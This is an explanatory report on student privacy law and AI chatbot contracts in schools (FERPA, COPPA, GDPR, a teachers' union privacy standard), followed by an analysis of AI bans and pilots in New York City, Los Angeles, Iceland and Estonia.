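| Google trains AI on the chats | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | Only with the school's permission |
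| Human reviewers read some chats | Yes | Only with the school's permission |
| How long Google keeps chats | 18 months by default, but up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them | 18 months by default |
| Who can change the 18 months | The user | The school's administrator |

Personal and school accounts differ mainly in how Google handles training and human review. If a student deletes a chat from a personal account after a reviewer has read it, Google keeps the reviewer's copy. Google stores chats for the same length of time by default on both accounts, so a school that wants students' chats deleted sooner has to change the setting.

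Google says it doesn't use personal Gemini chats to show ads, and promises to tell users if that changes. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a cheap paid plan. It doesn't show ads to ChatGPT Edu users or to users it identifies as under 18. OpenAI also trains its models on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

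These protections for minors work only if the company knows the user's age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company estimates users' ages and moves anyone it thinks is under 18 to a version with extra safety protections and parental controls. A 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult could still see ads. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* cites a 2026 study in which about one in five American 10- to 12-year-olds reported using generative AI apps, although most major apps require users to be at least 13.

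School contracts also have gaps. OpenAI promises schools that it won't sell student data, use it for targeted ads or build profiles of students for anything except providing the service, and that it will dispose of the data when the contract ends. But the privacy agreement doesn't mention training AI models. It lets OpenAI use the data in any way a separate services agreement permits, so a district has to read both documents to know what it has agreed to. OpenAI may also use data that no longer identifies anyone for any purpose privacy law allows, though it promises not to try to work out whose data it was.

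### When a school can share student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main American law on student records, applies to schools that receive federal education money. It generally requires them to get a parent's consent before sharing identifiable information from a child's education records with anyone outside the school.

The FERPA exception that matters most for chatbots lets schools share records with "school officials," who can include an outside company. The company must do a job that the school would otherwise give to its own employees, and the school must directly control how the company uses and keeps the records. The company can't pass them on except as FERPA allows. OpenAI's agreement with schools says that OpenAI is a school official, so a district that signs it can share student data with the company, and FERPA doesn't require the district to ask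 each parent.

OpenAI's own terms are stricter on this point. They forbid schools from letting minors use the service without consent from a parent or guardian, which the school must get. This applies to 17-year-olds as well as seven-year-olds.

A personal chatbot account usually fails the control test because the school doesn't control what the company does with the chats. Amelia Vance, head of the Public Interest Privacy Center, says in *Are Chatbots Safe for Kids?* (Prothero, 2025) that schools can't tell students to use such services without parental consent. This includes homework if a student has to use the chatbot or feels she has to. So a teacher who tells the class to get feedback on an essay from free ChatGPT may be causing a FERPA problem, but a student who decides to use it on her own isn't.

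Teachers using their own accounts could also violate student privacy law without realizing it. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in the summer of 2026, it promised to handle student data in line with FERPA. Sparks reports that in August the company clarified that teachers who upload student work, such as essays for feedback, might still violate the law unless their district has approved it.

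FERPA is also hard for families to enforce. Parents can complain to the Department of Education, but they can't sue a school under the law.

### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies, but not schools, to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law.

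According to K-12 Dive, schools can still consent in the parents' place as long as the company uses the data only for education. But this permission comes from FTC guidance and isn't written into the COPPA rule. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that in 2024 the FTC proposed adding it to the rule and requiring contracts that would put schools in control of the data.

The FTC (2025) left that proposal out of its final rule, published in April 2025, because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA that might conflict with it. Vance's organization, PIPC, called this "a flimsy excuse" and warned that schools and parents would remain uncertain about the law. The FTC has said it will keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

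The final rule did add some protection by requiring companies to get parental consent before they use a child's data for targeted advertising or disclose it to third parties. The rule took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of it.

Students have the least legal protection when they use a chatbot that no school has vetted. When a school gives an 11-year-old a Gemini account, COPPA covers her, but the school can probably consent on her parents' behalf. COPPA doesn't cover a 15-year-old with the same kind of account, but FERPA still limits what the school can share about him. If he chooses to use free ChatGPT at home, neither law protects the conversation, although state law might. OpenAI's terms also let it train on his chats unless he opts out.

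### Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of all ages, so it has no gap between 13 and 18 like the one in COPPA. The school usually decides how a company may use its students' data, and the company must follow the school's instructions. Before using student data in a way that could put students at high risk, a school must assess the dangers in writing. Google publishes a guide to help schools do this for Gemini.

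European parents aren't always asked for consent either, because public schools can often rely on their legal duty to educate children instead. For personal Gemini accounts, Google cites "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using chats to improve its models. Users who don't want this have to object, although Google asks for consent first in some cases, such as before it uses their audio recordings.

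Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions at school, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Complaints from parents and privacy groups

In May 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's online safety group, complained about Google's plan to offer Gemini to children under 13. The plan covered accounts that parents manage through Google's Family Link, not school accounts. In a letter to the FTC, EPIC and Fairplay (2025) wrote that Google's email to parents indicated the company would not get verifiable consent before collecting the new data. They asked the FTC to investigate whether this broke the law, and asked Google to stop the rollout until it had evidence that Gemini was safe, legal and suitable for young children.

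The legal dispute is about whether parents who had agreed to Family Link had also agreed to a chatbot. EPIC (2025) argued that adding Gemini was probably a "material change" in what Google collects, so Google had to ask parents for consent again. That seems reasonable, since a parent who set up an account so her son could watch videos may not have imagined him confiding in a chatbot. Smalley reports that Google says it won't use children's data to train AI. The groups replied that Google hadn't explained what would stop it from misusing the data internally or sharing it with others.

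In *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), Fairplay and its allies asked for a five-year pause on all generative AI that students use in school, from preschool through 12th grade. They want governments to use the time to have independent experts audit the products, set up a registry showing where each product keeps its data, and ban companies from profiting from student data. Faith Boninger, one of the five writers, also co-wrote the 2024 brief calling for a pause.

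The coalition says that some schools have given students generative AI without telling parents, and that some parents who tried to opt out faced "refusal or retaliation." Its source for the second claim is an NBC News report about parents opting out of school laptops, which doesn't show how schools respond to parents who object only to a chatbot. Opting out of a laptop is a bigger request, because most of a student's assignments may be on it.

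In December 2025, Haimson (2025), co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, asked New York City's school board to reject contracts with four AI vendors, three of which the board had already voted down in October. She wrote that one of them, EPS, collects and processes students' voices, and that the state considers voice data so sensitive that it advises schools to consult parents first. If voice data leaks, students can't easily change their voices as they could a password.

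Haimson (2026) complained that the city's education department had put Gemini on its website for teachers and was encouraging them to assign it, despite the privacy concerns that Fairplay and EPIC had raised. The city has since paused most student use of AI and plans to audit its technology contracts for privacy.

### Did anyone ask the parents?

In August 2026, Google opened Gemini to students in Google Classroom without first getting approval from schools or parents. Google (2026) told administrators that access would be "On by default for teachers and students of all ages," but would stay off wherever they had already turned off Gemini in Classroom for students. Administrators control the setting, so a parent who objects has to persuade the school.

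Google responded that it gave schools time to prepare by announcing the change in June, Jiang reports. But the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio learned about it from a news story. Other administrators found out only after the change, Torney writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Those schools couldn't have asked parents beforehand because they didn't know about the change.

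The new tab appeared only where students already had some access to Gemini, so a district may have asked parents for consent when it first granted that access. But a parent who agreed to let a high school student use the app for research hasn't clearly agreed to a chatbot built into the page where all the student's assignments appear. EPIC raised much the same problem about Family Link.

Torney also says that Google is rolling out a setting that personalizes recommendations using saved activity and location data, and that it is on by default even for school accounts of students under 18. It stays on unless someone notices it and turns it off. Torney adds that neither parents nor administrators can turn off the AI answers in Google Search.

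### What has happened and what people fear

The clearest recent harm to student privacy came from hacks of ordinary school software. In December 2024, a hacker used a stolen login to copy records from PowerSchool, a company that stores grades, addresses and other information for schools across North America. Federal prosecutors said the stolen data covered more than 60 million students, and a 19-year-old college student pleaded guilty in 2025. In December 2025, the FTC accused another school software company, Illuminate Education, of security failures that let a hacker get the data of about 10 million students.

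Neither case involved a chatbot, but both are relevant to chatbots because a company can keep its promises about training and advertising and still have the data stolen. Hackers who stole a school chatbot's records could get students' private questions as well as their grades and addresses. A school can limit the damage by keeping chats for three months instead of 18.

Deliberate misuse of school chatbot data is mostly a fear about the future. Fairplay's coalition warns that companies could use conversations to build intimate profiles of students and keep them on their devices longer, but it also says "we don't know" how companies will use student data. It is more specific about the reading program Amira, which it accuses of collecting students' voices to train its models. Even if true, this would be misuse only if the schools or parents hadn't agreed to it.

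In September 2025, the FTC ordered the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and several other chatbots to explain how they use and share what people tell the chatbots. It is also examining whether the companies comply with COPPA. The inquiry concerns chatbots that act as friends or confidants rather than school products, and the order is not a finding that any company broke the law.

### Stronger promises from Microsoft and Anthropic

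In September 2026, Microsoft became the first big AI company to sign a privacy standard from the American Federation of Teachers' training academy. Anthropic followed in November, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). Because Anthropic bars minors from Claude, its commitment mainly protects student work that teachers upload.

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) forbids companies to train AI on students' or teachers' data, even with names removed. It makes a narrow exception for detecting dangers such as self-harm, grooming and security threats. Companies can't sell the data or use it for advertising, and they can't log keystrokes or collect voice prints without the school's written approval. When a school deletes data, the company must erase it from its active systems within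 180 days.

The standard goes further than OpenAI's agreement, which allows any lawful use of data that no longer identifies a student. Under the standard, companies can still use anonymous technical data about product use to improve their products, but not to train AI models. The standard is also easier to enforce than FERPA. Outside auditors check compliance, and districts that adopt the standard can cancel their contracts and seek damages if a company breaks the rules, according to Fortune (2026).

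In *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (Gecker, 2026), Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the standard. She said that until now, a district's power to get good privacy terms often depended on how much money it had. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, called the protections meaningful but worried that schools would take them as a sign to use the product. His worry is reasonable, because privacy protections don't stop students from having a chatbot do their homework.

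The standard may not cover every chatbot that schools use. It applies to products "primarily designed and marketed" for education and excludes general-purpose workplace tools, even when a school buys them. Copilot is also an office product, so a district would be wise to ask Microsoft in writing whether the version its students use is covered. For children under 13, the school may still have to get parents' consent or switch the product off.

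Google, the largest supplier of technology to American schools, hadn't said by mid-September whether it would offer similar protections. OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to finalizing its own agreement. On December 3, the presidents of the union and Microsoft called for privacy rules for classroom AI in a joint article, *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too* (Weingarten and Smith, 2026). Microsoft has a commercial reason to want such rules, since it has already accepted limits that some of its competitors haven't. The standard covers only schools in the United States, so it wouldn't protect a child using Grok in El Salvador even if xAI signed it.

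## How school systems have responded

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States each announced a year-long ban on generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures on request. New York City's ban covers students through eighth grade, and Los Angeles's covers all students. Iceland had already started a national pilot in which only teachers use chatbots. Estonia instead worked with OpenAI to adapt ChatGPT for its schools. None of the four policies can stop students from using ordinary chatbots on their phones at home.

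### New York City

New York City's ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the city's total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). It starts with two-year-olds in the city's earliest preschool program. Mayor Zohran Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a 16-year-old can learn to handle. He and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems and by talking with teachers and classmates.

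Mamdani also said he had "yet to see a study" in which AI benefited elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). His claim is close to the truth. Google's philanthropic arm helped fund the best trial with middle schoolers, the one in Sierra Leone, and only the eighth graders gained. The Arizona study of an AI mathematics tutor was also favorable, but it wasn't randomized. But the evidence of harm is also mostly about teenagers, so the city's policy for seven-year-olds is based on caution rather than trial results.

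Up to 50,000 high school students, about 5 percent of all the city's students, can join pilots of five approved AI programs, with a teacher present and for no more than 45 minutes a week. Mamdani stressed that none of the five is a chatbot, but one of them, Edia, coaches students through math step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning, much as a tutoring chatbot does. Students may use Edia only in class and never for homework, which is sensible given the results of trials of tutoring chatbots.

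Students in career courses such as computer science can also use AI under supervision, and every high schooler must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong. The city makes exceptions at all ages for students with disabilities and those learning English. For example, a student with severe cerebral palsy can still type with eye-tracking software, and teachers can use a translation app to talk with students and parents. Teachers can use AI to plan lessons but not to grade.

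For the youngest children, the ban mainly affects software that schools had already bought. Officials said they would turn off the AI in more than 38 programs, including the reading tutor Amira, and remove any product whose AI they couldn't turn off. One council member said he had received dozens of complaints the year before from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to AI programs.

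### What New York can learn in a year

City officials present the ban as a year for study. A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one," but in late November the city was still developing "a limited evaluation plan" for the pilots, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The city's standard software review checks privacy and security, but does not yet check whether a program helps students learn.

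Students in the pilots may also use AI too little for any effect to be measurable. They get about 15 minutes a week with Quill, a reading and writing program, or nine hours over a 36-week school year. In Sierra Leone, the target was 12 hours in eight weeks, and the estimated gain was still very uncertain. Officials could improve their chances of detecting an effect by using a lottery to choose classes whenever more apply than the city can take, then giving the classes that were and weren't chosen the same test without AI. Instead, they are reviewing applications case by case. The ban itself will be even harder to judge because it began in every elementary and middle school at once, leaving no comparison group.

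The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of parents, students and teachers, wanted the city to go further and keep AI out of every grade for two years. It called the pilots "dangerous" and said they treat students as "guinea pigs and unpaid beta testers," K-12 Dive reports. The complaint about missing evaluations looks justified, but trying the programs with 5 percent of students, with teacher supervision, is a fairly cautious way to get evidence.

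New York has changed its policy on chatbots several times. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that the city blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but by May the chancellor at the time was ready to "embrace" it. In March 2026, officials proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. Parents protested, and Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark." The protests seem to have contributed more to the ban than any new study did. They also make the city less likely to quietly drop this ban, as it did in 2023.

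### Los Angeles

Los Angeles blocked generative AI for an estimated 378,000 students of all ages. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools if they had taken a lesson on digital citizenship and read the district's rules. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay in place while the district reviewed how students should use AI and what safeguards they needed. The review is a reason to pause, but it doesn't explain why the same rule should apply to every age group.

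The announcement surprised even the school board members on the district's new AI committee, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, largely agreed with the decision but didn't expect the pause to last forever. Her committee has meetings scheduled through April 2027 and is supposed to propose a permanent policy.

The district enforces the ban with a web filter on its laptops and a similar tool on its tablets. The filter also works on a student's own computer while she is signed in to her district profile, but otherwise the district can't stop her from using AI on her own devices. So the ban restricts a student whose only computer comes from the school more than a classmate who owns a laptop, though either could use a phone. That difference protects the poorer student if chatbots mostly do students' homework for them, but puts her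 at a disadvantage if they mostly explain things.

### Can a district switch AI off?

Even on school devices, a complete ban may be impossible. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, who studies AI and education at Stanford, says generative AI is now hard to separate from other software. It helps lay out slides in PowerPoint and suggests the next words in some email programs. Lee thinks districts that announce a ban probably mean chatbots and other tools that will write an essay or solve a math problem.

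Google Search is a harder case because it puts an AI answer above the ordinary results and offers a chatbot-like "AI Mode." Torney reports that these search features completed all 180 homework assignments that testers at Common Sense Media gave them. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries, but a student who searches for the causes of the French Revolution may read part of the summary before she can decide to ignore it.

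In November, Google announced that schools would have to opt in to AI to keep using its search engine. The Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*). The district may have to choose between giving up Google Search and weakening its ban.

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group urging caution about AI in schools, says it is "a lazy argument" that districts shouldn't try to ban AI because it is everywhere. She is right that an imperfect ban can still do some good. A school that blocks ChatGPT but not the AI in PowerPoint has removed the easiest way to get an essay written in class. Clancy also hopes that bans will push companies to remove the worst features from their products, but Google's announcement suggests that even the country's two biggest districts may not have that much influence.

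### Iceland and Estonia

Iceland's teachers-only pilot began in the 2025–26 school year. Thordis Sigurdardottir, who directs the national education agency, told Singer that using less brain power or critical thinking "is definitely not what we want." Because the pilot excludes students, teachers can discover a chatbot's mistakes before any child relies on it in class. But the planned study of how those teachers use chatbots can't measure the chatbots' effect on students' learning.

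Estonia's AI Leap started in the same school year on the opposite assumption, that it was too late to keep teenagers away from AI. Estonia pressed American companies to adapt their products because of worries that some students were having AI do whole assignments, and researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on the version of ChatGPT that replies with questions. Teachers were trained on ChatGPT and Gemini, and some high schools took part in a national training day for students.

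Ivo Visak, who runs the foundation that helps manage the program, wants students to understand that chatbots can be useful but can also "do a lot of harm." He said some students now use chatbots to write practice questions for tests. This is one of the more promising uses, because students who answer the questions themselves have to recall what they studied.

Estonia's excellent PISA 2025 scores can't be a result of AI Leap, since students took the test before the program began. The large Tartu and Stanford study of Estonian students will be a better guide to the program's effects, especially if it includes tests without a chatbot. Even if the results are good, it may be hard to tell what helped, because Estonia changed the chatbot, trained the teachers and taught students about AI at around the same time.

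### Which harms each policy can prevent

The bans in New York and Los Angeles can stop chatbots from replacing students' classwork. If a sixth grader has 20 minutes to write a paragraph about volcanoes and no AI on her laptop, she will probably write it herself. Iceland doesn't give students chatbots, so school-supplied ones can't replace their classwork either. But much of the evidence of the worst harm, including the losses in the Chinese county, comes from homework that students did with apps they chose themselves.

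At the press conference, a reporter told Samuels that students were using AI at home to cheat and asked what tools teachers would get to combat it. Samuels said that the city would keep helping teachers deal with AI use at home and that conversations with parents were important. He didn't name any tools or changes to homework.

Supervised tests are one possible answer, since students who know they will have to work alone have a reason to practice alone, but they clearly aren't enough. Students in the Chinese county faced monthly closed-book exams as well as entrance exams, and many still had AI do their homework. Students in the Turkish trial copied answers even though they knew they would have an exam in the same session. Teachers can use a supervised test to find out what students haven't learned, but by then the students have already missed the practice.

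Moving the practice into class should do more. A history teacher could have students read three sources at home and then write the essay by hand in class, using only their notes. A student who had a chatbot summarize the sources might struggle, but she would still have to build the argument herself. The teacher would lose a lesson of teaching time, and students can't write a ten-page paper in 45 minutes. Schools that want to keep long papers could have students write parts of them in class or answer questions about the finished paper aloud. Both take teachers' time, and a teacher with 150 students can't spend ten minutes questioning each one about every essay.

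Estonia's policy is the only one of the four that offers students an alternative to the ordinary ChatGPT at home. Its adapted chatbot can help a student who is stuck on a problem in the evening and wants to understand it. But students can easily switch to the ordinary ChatGPT, so the adapted version protects them mainly when a teacher makes sure they use it or when they already want to learn.

### Advice by age

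Any grade cutoff, including New York's between eighth and ninth grade, is a matter of judgment. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) describes a new Harvard resource that recommends suitable uses of AI at different ages. It treats a child's age and the skills she is developing as factors that can change AI's effect on learning. That makes sense, because a 16-year-old who lets a chatbot correct the spelling in a history essay loses little, but a seven-year-old is still learning to spell.

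There isn't much good evidence about seven-year-olds, even with 5,000 studies. The Stanford reviews found little strong evidence at any age, and none of the student tools they list with a grade level was for children below fifth grade. Until researchers run trials with younger children, advice about them has to rely heavily on what psychologists know about how children learn to read, count and get along with other people.

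### Waiting, or supervised use now

The case for waiting is strongest for young children. A seven-year-old needs to learn to read and do arithmetic before she can judge what a chatbot tells her, and there is no good evidence that a chatbot would teach her either skill better than her teacher does. She also loses little by waiting, since she won't need AI skills for a job for years. If early use turns out to weaken learning, she could struggle to catch up. So even someone who thinks serious harm is unlikely can reasonably want to wait.

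Moratoriums are more useful if people learn something while they last. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, hopes they will produce ideas for building safe school products, and told Klein that "we're just not even close" now. She would rather let schools or communities decide than impose one rule on a huge district. That would also let researchers compare schools that use AI with schools that don't, although they would have to account for other differences between the two groups.

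For a 16-year-old, the best argument is for supervised use now, because she probably uses a chatbot already and her school is mostly deciding whether anyone will teach her to use it well. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that supporters of AI lessons consider school the ideal place for them because teachers can provide support and safeguards. If schools don't teach these lessons, some teenagers will learn from well-informed parents or private tutors, and others will learn only how to get answers. Michael Martin, the Ohio principal whose students nearly all had Gemini on their phones, said in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) that the issue is "who is learning to use AI," not who has it.

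Some evidence supports this worry about inequality. In PISA, richer students were more likely to have had lessons on judging AI's answers, though the lessons had no clear link with science scores after adjusting for background. Supervised chatbots might not close the gap either. In Sierra Leone, where everyone in a class had the same chatbot and teacher, the students who were already ahead gained the most.

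The argument also supports teaching teenagers about AI much more than putting a chatbot in every subject. New York's two required lessons reach every high schooler, including those in schools that would never apply for a pilot, but they total only 90 minutes a year. They may also come too late for some students. In the Chinese county, AI users in grades 7 to 9 lost more than older users. A New York seventh grader who already has ChatGPT do her homework won't get her first required lesson about AI until ninth grade.
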